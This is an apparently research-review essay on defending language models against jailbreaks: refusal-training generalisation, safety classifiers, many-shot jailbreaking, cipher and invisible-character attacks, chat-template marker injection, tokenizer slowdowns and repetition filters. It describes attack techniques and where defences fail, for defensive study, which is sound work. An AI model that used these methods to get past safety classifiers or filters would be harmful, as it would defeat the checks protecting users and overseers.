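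Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, measured how far refusals spread when the training data contains no variants of the requests. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on up to 5,000 plain harmful requests with refusals, mixed with harmless requests. The model then handled other plain requests well but did poorly on four kinds of attack absent from training: disguises that circulate online, a cipher, questions in the past tense, and persuasion.

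The researchers next drew up to 128 answers to each request and judged only the best one. This cut the attacks' success rate by an average of 60 percent, and to below 10 percent for the online disguises and the cipher. They conclude that the model already contains the knowledge needed to refuse, but that training on short, direct refusals doesn't reliably make it use that knowledge. However, the test is generous, because a model that refused at random 5 percent of the time would have a 99.9 percent chance of refusing at least once in 128 attempts.

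*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a more recent result that looks much better, using a defence that learns which attention heads to adjust and by how much. Its developers trained the defence on three families of harmful prompts together and then on each family alone.

| Harmful examples in training | Attacks rejected | Harmless requests passed | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
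| Disguises written by people | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| Gibberish found by gradient search | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |

Training on plain requests alone worked about as well as training on all three families. The rejection rates are averages, so the model could still be weak against one kind of attack. Only the gibberish resembles a rare input, and it is not easy to produce.

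The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Wang, Qin and colleagues had to teach refusal to a model that had never learned it. A defence that only adjusts attention heads cannot add much knowledge, so it probably relies on distinctions the model already makes. If so, its success supports the claim by Wang, Qin and colleagues that the model already has the knowledge and that ordinary refusal training makes poor use of it.

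### Separate classifiers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate classifier to block harmful prompts or answers. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how quickly such a classifier could adapt to a newly observed attack. They gave a language model one example of the attack and had it write similar prompts for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 for each kind of attack. They then fine-tuned a classifier on these prompts and on harmless messages.

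With one observed example of each of six kinds of attack, new attacks of the same kind succeeded 99.6 percent less often, and altered versions succeeded 93.6 percent less often. Training the classifier on variants of the observed examples, rather than only on copies of them, lowered the success rate across both sets of attacks from about 12 percent to about 1.3 percent.

One of the six kinds comes close to the test described above. The classifier trained on requests written in a letter-shifting cipher or as numeric character codes, and the altered version used Morse code. But a classifier can block a harmful request in Morse code because it recognizes the request's meaning or because it blocks anything that looks encoded. Peng and colleagues' test cannot distinguish these explanations because they measured needless refusals on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which probably contain few ciphers.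 One of their published cipher variants also decodes to a muddled question that has lost most of its harmful purpose, and examples like that teach a classifier more about a request's form than its meaning.

Anthropic used much more varied training data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They used a model without refusal training to write requests and answers for each item. They then translated and paraphrased these texts, changed the system prompts, applied known attack techniques and combined several of these changes. They also used another model to generate more attacks, and added harmless text to help reduce needless refusals. They trained two classifiers on this data. One reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway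 through.

The team tested the system with 5,681 attack attempts built from techniques and transformations that were absent from the training data. They had removed attempts that failed even against a model without refusal training, so unreadable prompts did not inflate the result. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its own safety training, 86 percent of the attempts succeeded. Adding the classifiers reduced that to less than 5 percent. The system refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in the sample of 5,000, and needed 23.7 percent more compute. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry, the subject the classifiers covered.

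This is the largest published test on left-out transformations, but the team apparently included the left-out attacks in the collection it used to set the blocking thresholds. The classifier that reads answers also did better on the left-out attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues explain that a new disguise for a prompt does not necessarily produce a new kind of answer, and that odd prompts often lead to odd answers, which look more suspicious. Part of the success therefore came from inspecting text that the disguise had not changed.

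The better-known human test involved an earlier prototype. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single method. Many tried encodings, but the most successful reports relied on harmless-sounding paraphrases and on very long answers that the automatic grader scored highly. Rare forms were evidently not the prototype's weakest point. The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which was too much for practical use.

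### What the 2026 version changed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request across a long harmless text, or have the model answer in a code that made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. The new version uses an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the prompt.

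To save compute, the team added a first stage that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. In the final system, this stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to values the guarded model has already computed.

| System | Compute, relative to the old design | Serious vulnerabilities / attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
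| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new design uses much less compute. If the old design still added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 2025 rate of 0.38 percent, but their own version of the old design had a rate of only 0.073 percent, so the new design accounts for less of the drop than their comparison suggests.

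The gain in safety is plausible but uncertain because the counts are small. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would find between three and four serious vulnerabilities on average, and there would be about a one in nine chance of finding one or none. Expert testers outside the main programme also found methods that worked against the two-classifier cascade on all the questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

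Disguising a request can also make the model's answers less accurate. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult multiple-choice science questions from 74.2 percent to 32.3 and 49 percent. Guessing gives about 25 percent, so one attack removed most of the model's advantage over chance and the other removed about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

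### Many examples in one prompt

Prompt length differs from other sources of rare inputs because an attacker can always make a prompt a little longer than anything in the training data. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then added a real request. In their tests on Claude 2.0, five dialogues had no effect, while 256 consistently got the model to comply.

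The effect follows a power law. If *P* is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after *n* examples, then on average

−log *P* = *C n*<sup>−α</sup> + *K*

The constant *C* sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, α sets how fast the examples wear down the resistance, and *K* is a floor that no number of examples can get below. If *K* is zero, taking logarithms again gives a straight line:

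log(−log *P*) = log *C* − α log *n*

The line has intercept log *C* and slope −α. Learning from examples in a prompt follows the same kind of curve on tasks unrelated to safety.

As a made-up example, suppose the harmful answer is a single word, *C* is 10, α is 0.5 and *K* is 0. With 100 examples, −log *P* is 10/√100 = 1, so *P* is about 37 percent. The table compares this model with one whose training doubled *C* and one whose training halved α.

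| Examples | Original model | *C* doubled | α halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 4.2% |
| 400 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 10.7% |
| 1,600 | 77.9% | 60.7% | 20.6% |

Doubling *C* greatly lowers the probability at 25 examples, but the attacker can cancel this by sending four times as many. Multiplying *C* by *f* multiplies the number of examples needed by *f*<sup>1/α</sup>. Halving α does far more, raising the number of examples needed to reach 37 percent from 100 to 10,000. If α were zero, extra examples would have no effect. Raising *K* would also help, no matter how many examples the attacker sent. With *K* at 3, the probability could never exceed 5 percent.

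Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised the intercept but did not flatten the slope. They then trained models specifically to respond harmlessly to prompts with up to ten harmful examples, and tested them on prompts with up to 30. The slope still hardly changed. Such training may be enough if the context window is short, but combining the examples with another attack can lower the intercept again.

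### Can training flatten the slope?

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some contained a long run of harmful or insulting replies followed by a proper one, and the rest were normal conversations and exercises in learning from examples. They then tested the model on two sets of harmful questions that were absent from training. Adding harmful examples to the prompt now made harmful answers slightly less likely instead of more likely, and with 48 examples the model gave almost none. It also refused fewer harmless requests than before and could still learn from harmless examples.

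The two papers probably disagree because they left different things out of training. Anil and colleagues tested prompts three times as long as those in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with between 8 and 49 harmful examples, then tested new topics with at most 48 examples, which is within the range of lengths used in training.

Their projection suggests that length remains a problem. On new questions from a dataset used in training, the slope flattened but did not disappear, and they estimate that harmful answers would return at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They call this four times the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues, in their work on filler text, gave Llama 3.1 up to 128,000 tokens of examples, so the model can accept prompts much longer than the projected failure point. A window of a million tokens would hold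 about 8,000 examples of that size.

A newer defence involves no training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, add one fixed example of a refused request to the end of every prompt. They tested four models with 32 to 256 harmful examples:

| Model | Highest attack success without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
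| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | At most 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | At most 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.1% | At most 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.7% | At most 2.1% |

The undefended figures for Llama and Qwen are slightly uncertain because the paper reports the same two values in one place as results for 32 examples and in another as peaks at greater lengths. The fall is too large for this uncertainty to matter much.

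Chen and colleagues explain the attack as a temporary form of harmful fine-tuning, which the refusal example reverses. This explanation is incomplete because text added at the end cannot change how the model processed the request before it. More likely, the model follows the most recent example. When the researchers put the refusal at the start of the prompt, Llama's rate on one benchmark was 58 percent, close to the 63.5 percent without the defense. Anil and colleagues had also found that refusals placed at the start helped little.

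Chen and colleagues also tested two methods that fine-tune the model on multi-turn conversations. Across four kinds of attack and two benchmarks, these methods lowered the average attack success rate on Llama from 76.7 percent to 33.3 and 30.3 percent, while the single added example lowered it to 2.8 percent. The more effective fine-tuning method raised needless refusals on one test from 9 to 28 percent, while the added example left them almost unchanged at 9.2 percent.

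### One family at a time, or one general skill?

Some researchers expect that developers will have to cover each family of rare forms separately in safety training. Others hope that training on a wide enough variety of forms will teach a model to judge what a request means, whatever its form.

Several results suggest that safety training needs to cover rare forms of a request separately. Training on prompts with ten examples did not protect against prompts with thirty. Kim and colleagues found that post-training made Llama 3.1 8B more resistant to harmful examples but not to harmless ones. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that harmful examples never worked on GPT-5.4 when presented directly, but the same content worked in 58 percent of attempts when it was part of an abstract task. When Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a model on successful attacks, the improvement did not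 reliably carry over from text to code, for example, which was one reason they turned to classifiers.

The best evidence that variety helps comes from those classifiers. They stopped most attacks that used unfamiliar transformations, and they generally improved as the team added more kinds of transformation to the training data. Using more variants also improved protection in Peng and colleagues' experiment, including against altered attacks.

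The favourable results therefore come mostly from separate classifiers, and the unfavourable ones mostly from models that have to refuse on their own. A classifier has an easier job because it can inspect the answer, which is often in plain language even when the request is not. It can also block an odd form such as Morse code outright without affecting many ordinary users. So variety in training seems to improve protection against unfamiliar forms, but it is much less clear that it teaches a model to judge the decoded meaning. Most of these tests did not include harmless requests in the left-out forms, which would show whether a model was judging the meaning or only reacting to the form.

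Reasoning before answering could reduce the need for safety training on each rare form. A model can first write out an encoded request in plain text, the form that safety training covers best, and then decide whether to refuse. Wang, Qin and colleagues trained a model to reason through each request and check its reasoning before answering, and report that this greatly improved its resistance to the attacks left out of training.

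*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compares ordinary instruction training with training on a larger model's reasoning about safety. In the attack, a language model kept rewording its request over several turns. Training on reasoning lowered the attack's success rate from 68 to 18 percent for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 88 to 68 percent for Llama 3.2 1B, perhaps because such a small model reasons poorly. The attack used ordinary prose, so these figures are only indirect evidence about encodings.

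A model can work out what a harmful request means and still comply. The reasoning models that Fu and colleagues tested often gave unsafe responses to harmful requests that they had to piece together from fragments. Very long reasoning can also weaken the internal signal linked to refusal, as it did in Qwen3-14B. Reasoning is therefore likely to help more with an unfamiliar encoding than with a prompt that is unusual mainly for its length.

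## What can filters and limits do once a model is deployed?

Retraining a model takes weeks or longer, but a provider can add a filter to a running service within a day and remove it if it causes trouble. Requests and responses pass through many ordinary programs between the user and the model, and the provider can add a filter or a limit to any of them.

### Cleaning the text

Unicode often has several characters for what people regard as the same letter. Normalization replaces these variants with one standard form. For example, full-width letters such as "ｃａｔ" exist so that Latin text lines up with Chinese characters. A broad version of normalization called NFKC turns them into plain "cat", so the tokenizer can use its normal entry for the word.

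The same rule turns raised digits into ordinary ones. A user's question about whether 2⁵ = 32 becomes a question about whether 25 = 32, and code that prints "10 m²" now prints "10 m2". A narrower version, NFC, leaves raised digits unchanged, but it also leaves the full-width letters unchanged.

Neither version changes the Cyrillic "а" in "cаt", because Unicode treats it as a different letter from the Latin "a". A provider could add a table that maps look-alikes to Latin letters, but the table would also change the Russian word for wasp, "оса", whose letters all have Latin look-alikes, into "oca", the name of an Andean root vegetable. Changing only words that mix alphabets is safer. This fixes "cаt" and leaves "оса" unchanged, but it still damages "hν", the expression for a photon's energy, which combines a Latin and a Greek letter.

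Filtering invisible characters requires similar care. Graves recommends removing tag characters and suspicious zero-width sequences, but warns that removing every zero-width character would break Indic scripts and emoji. The emoji of a woman at a computer, for instance, is a woman emoji and a laptop emoji joined by a zero-width character. Tag characters also have a legitimate use, since the flags of England, Scotland and Wales each contain six of them. Limiting the number of invisible characters in a row probably works better than banning them. In Graves's zero-width code, a hidden instruction of 12 characters takes 96 consecutive invisible ones, far more than ordinary writing needs. Graves did not test any of these filters.

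If a user types the text of the marker that closes the user's turn, and the tokenizer converts it into the real marker, which is a reserved token, the user can then write in somebody else's role. Deleting the typed text would prevent this, but it would also spoil a programmer's question about chat templates, and the text on either side of the deletion can join to form a new marker. It is better to have the tokenizer split the typed marker into ordinary tokens.

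A length limit is the simplest control, but it should count characters, because counting tokens requires running the tokenizer first. *A warning about tiktoken, BPE, and OpenAI models* (Willison, 2024) relays a warning that a 100,000-character string could tie up a server that sends it straight to tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library.

### When the tokenizer stalls

A simple byte-pair tokenizer repeatedly scans all neighbouring pairs and applies the highest-priority merge. A piece of *n* characters can need almost *n* merges, and each scan covers up to *n* pairs, so the work grows with *n*².

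This rarely matters, because most tokenizers first cut the text into words, numbers and punctuation, and merge only within those pieces. In the opening of *Moby-Dick*, the pieces averaged 4.3 bytes and none was longer than 17, according to *What Makes LLM Tokenization Slow?*. A run of dashes has no such boundary, so it stays in one piece. Merging 32,768 characters takes about 131,000 steps (8,192 × 4²) when they are split into pieces of four, but can take as many as 1.1 billion (32,768²) when they form a single piece.

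A user of OpenAI's software for gpt-oss, dzhulgakov, in *Extremely slow (quadratic) tokenization speed for a sequence of dashes*, timed this against a tokenizer from the company Hugging Face that produces the same tokens:

| Dashes | OpenAI's library | Hugging Face's library |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.134 s | 0.003 s |
| 16,384 | 0.561 s | 0.006 s |
| 32,768 | 2.224 s | 0.014 s |

Doubling the length roughly quadruples the time OpenAI's library takes. At that rate, a million dashes would take it about 35 minutes, compared with about half a second for the other library.

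The usual fix is to keep the candidate pairs in a priority queue, a structure that returns the best candidate without a new scan. The work then grows with *n* log *n*. The developer l0rinc (2024) proposed this for tiktoken and measured a fortyfold speed-up on words of 20,000 characters. The patch keeps the simple scan for pieces under 500 characters, where a queue is slower.

It is unclear whether tiktoken still has the problem. *What Makes LLM Tokenization Slow?* describes tiktoken as using a queue for pieces of at least 100 bytes. But Jiang and Gong (2026), in *Incremental BPE Tokenization*, report quadratic time on certain inputs, and the documentation of a rival library, *tiktoken 3.7.0*, also lists OpenAI's version as using a plain scan. A provider can find out by timing its own copy on a long run of characters. Faster replacements exist. GitHub's *So many tokens, so little time* describes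 one whose running time grows linearly with input length, which GitHub wanted because it processes billions of source files from strangers.

### Perplexity and compression

A perplexity filter rejects a prompt if a language model assigns its tokens too low a probability on average. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), such a filter caught every gibberish string that a gradient search had produced and let through all the plain requests in the same test set. The filter may add little computation, because a model calculates these probabilities anyway. But *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, which are naturally hard to predict.

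Long repetition passes this filter easily because its perplexity is close to the minimum. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) ranked 50-character snippets of human writing by perplexity, and the two lowest were repetitions of one short string. A provider could also reject text with very low perplexity, but that would block quotations the model has memorized, such as a famous speech or a software licence.

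Compression ratio, the compressed size divided by the original size, can distinguish the quoted speech from the repeated word. A program such as gzip replaces repeated text with pointers, each giving the distance back to an earlier copy and the number of bytes to copy. One pointer covers up to 258 bytes, so the 60,000 bytes of "apple " repeated ten thousand times need about 233 pointers. Even at three bytes per pointer, a high estimate, the result is about 700 bytes, a ratio of 0.012. Human-written texts in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) had an average ratio of 0.54. A filter that blocks text with a ratio below 0.1 would block the repeated word but allow the speech, which compresses like other prose.

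The compressor works on bytes, so the number of tokens in the repeated phrase doesn't matter, as it did for OpenAI's first repetition filter. But the filter can still miss a run of repeated text if it measures the whole input at once. A thousand copies of "apple " inside 54,000 bytes of prose give a ratio of about 0.49, so the filter should check short windows of text separately. Some harmless files, such as logs and nearly empty spreadsheets, also compress extremely well. For these, the software could shorten the run and tell the model how many copies it removed, which loses much less than a refusal.

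*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) found that perplexity alone did not clearly separate encoded prompts from plain ones, and counted characters per token instead. A 613-character passage from a speech took 128 tokens in plain English and 294 in a letter-shifting cipher, because the scrambled words match only short vocabulary entries. With a threshold between 2.7 and 2.9 characters per token, this count correctly classified over 99 percent of about 120,000 English prompts. Chinese and Arabic have few characters per token even in plain text, so the method needs a second tokenizer to recognize them. The method also misses repetition, since one token in gpt-oss's vocabulary covers 64 dashes.

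### Limits on the answer

A prompt that passes all these checks can still send the model into a loop. *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* compares four remedies on three models that read pictures and text. An optimizer produced the attackers' images and strings, so they are not easy to produce, but they cause a similar failure. The loop rates and lengths below are averages over eight combinations of model and attack.

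| Remedy | Answers that loop | Average length in tokens | Accuracy on normal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 2,693 | 80.5% |
| Output cap | 84.0% | 618 | 80.5% |
| Blocking repeated phrases | 1.5% | 26 | 80.25% |
| AUSteer, which adjusts selected activations | 48.0% | 1,865 | 68.25% |
| Tokenwise Residual Comparison | 28.5% | 864 | 80.0% |

An output cap stops the answer after a fixed number of tokens. It barely affects how often the model loops, but it limits how much compute each loop uses.

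Tokenwise Residual Comparison, the paper's own method, changes the model's internal values. Each block in the network adds its result to a running vector, the residual stream. If the answer repeats every *q* tokens, the additions at positions *t* and *t* + *q* should be nearly the same. For each layer *l*, the method therefore averages

|*R*<sub>l,t+q</sub> − *R*<sub>l,t</sub>|

where *R*<sub>l,t</sub> is what the block adds at position *t*. It looks for a layer where this difference is small compared with normal answers and stays steady over the next few layers. In the attention blocks this was nearly always the network's second layer. There, the method takes the 5 percent of entries with the largest differences and shrinks them by about 73 percent whenever the model runs.

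The method cut the average loop rate from 85.5 to 28.5 percent, a reduction of two-thirds. The paper reports this as a 57 percent reduction, but 57 is the difference in percentage points. The method worked better on altered images, the kind of attack used to tune it, where loops fell to 8 percent, compared with 41 percent for text attacks. A low loop rate doesn't guarantee a useful answer. In one combination, answers shrank to an average of five tokens, and the test did not check whether they answered the question.

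Phrase blocking is simpler. It forbids any token that would complete a phrase of *n* tokens already in the answer. Its loop rate is far lower, apparently with almost no loss of accuracy, but the normal questions could hardly reveal a loss because their answers averaged about two tokens in the paper's most detailed analysis of them. With *n* = 3, a model asked to write "signal" ten times has to stop after three, because the fourth copy would complete "signal signal signal" a second time. A three-token name could appear only once per answer, and most programs and tables would be impossible to write. A larger *n* allows more legitimate repetition but lets a loop run longer.

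Tokenwise Residual Comparison includes five harmless prompts that ask for exactly ten copies of a word. The internal signal on these prompts looked like the signal on ordinary requests, which is encouraging, but the paper compares only the signal, not the answers the model gives with the suppression switched on.

Developers of speech recognition have more practical experience, since their models also write text token by token and get stuck in loops. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) reports that a flat limit of 200 tokens, on clips averaging 2.4 seconds, left enough room for loops to push the character error rate above 100 percent. Blocking repeated phrases, searching more widely for the best transcript, and scaling the limit to the clip's duration together lowered the rate by 26 points. A small flat limit would have cut off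 real speech in the longest clips, which last over 18 seconds.

*CAST* (2026) describes a television captioning system that responds when a phrase occurs six times in a row by transcribing the segment again with more randomness, instead of deleting words. It waits for six repetitions because a speaker may really say "no no no". Only 0.61 percent of 9,001 segments triggered a second transcription. Chat services could copy the approach, with an exception for users who ask for repetition. They would also have to check that it still works after a change of software. OpenAI's speech model Whisper comes with a compression-ratio threshold for its own output, but *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that vLLM, a popular program for running models, does not expose it.

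### Treating the symptom

Filters and limits leave the fault in the model. OpenAI's filters against repeated words, for instance, left the memorized text in the model. Anyone who runs an open model can also leave the filters out. GlitchPatch and the patch for the sink neurons act closer to the cause, but each covers only one family of inputs and has to be prepared separately for every model.

False alarms are the more immediate problem. Suppose a service receives 10 million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are attacks, and a filter catches every attack but also flags 0.2 percent of harmless prompts. That is about 20,000 harmless prompts a day, or 20 for every attack. Refusing every flagged prompt would block too many harmless ones, but the flagged prompts are few enough to run a slower second check on each.

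Filters make the most sense when a simple rule covers a whole family of inputs that hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to send, such as 96 invisible characters in a row or a word repeated ten thousand times. New ciphers are too easy to invent for fixed rules to keep up, so trained classifiers have a better chance of catching them. Developers should keep testing the model with all filters off, or they will not notice when a new version handles these inputs worse.

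### Text that arrives after the filter

A filter on the user's message doesn't cover what an agent reads later. The 14-character Python expression `"apple "*10000` is short, doesn't compress much and uses normal characters, so it passes every check described here. If the agent runs it and prints the result, 60,000 characters enter its context. Similarly, the contents of a compressed file or a Base64 message appear only after the agent decodes it, and a web page the agent reads may not have existed when the user wrote the request.

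The obvious remedy is to run the same checks on every tool result before the model reads it, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. The Gemini researchers' perplexity test similarly scored only the part of the prompt that an attacker could control, such as a retrieved email. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent per check, an agent that makes 200 tool calls has a 33 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A filter that stopped the task at any alarm would therefore cut short about a third of harmless jobs of that length.

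Graves also suggests flagging programs that decode Unicode characters, though programmers often have good reasons to write them. A capable model can decode a short message in its reasoning without using a tool. The plain text then never passes through an input filter, so a provider would have to inspect the reasoning or the answer.
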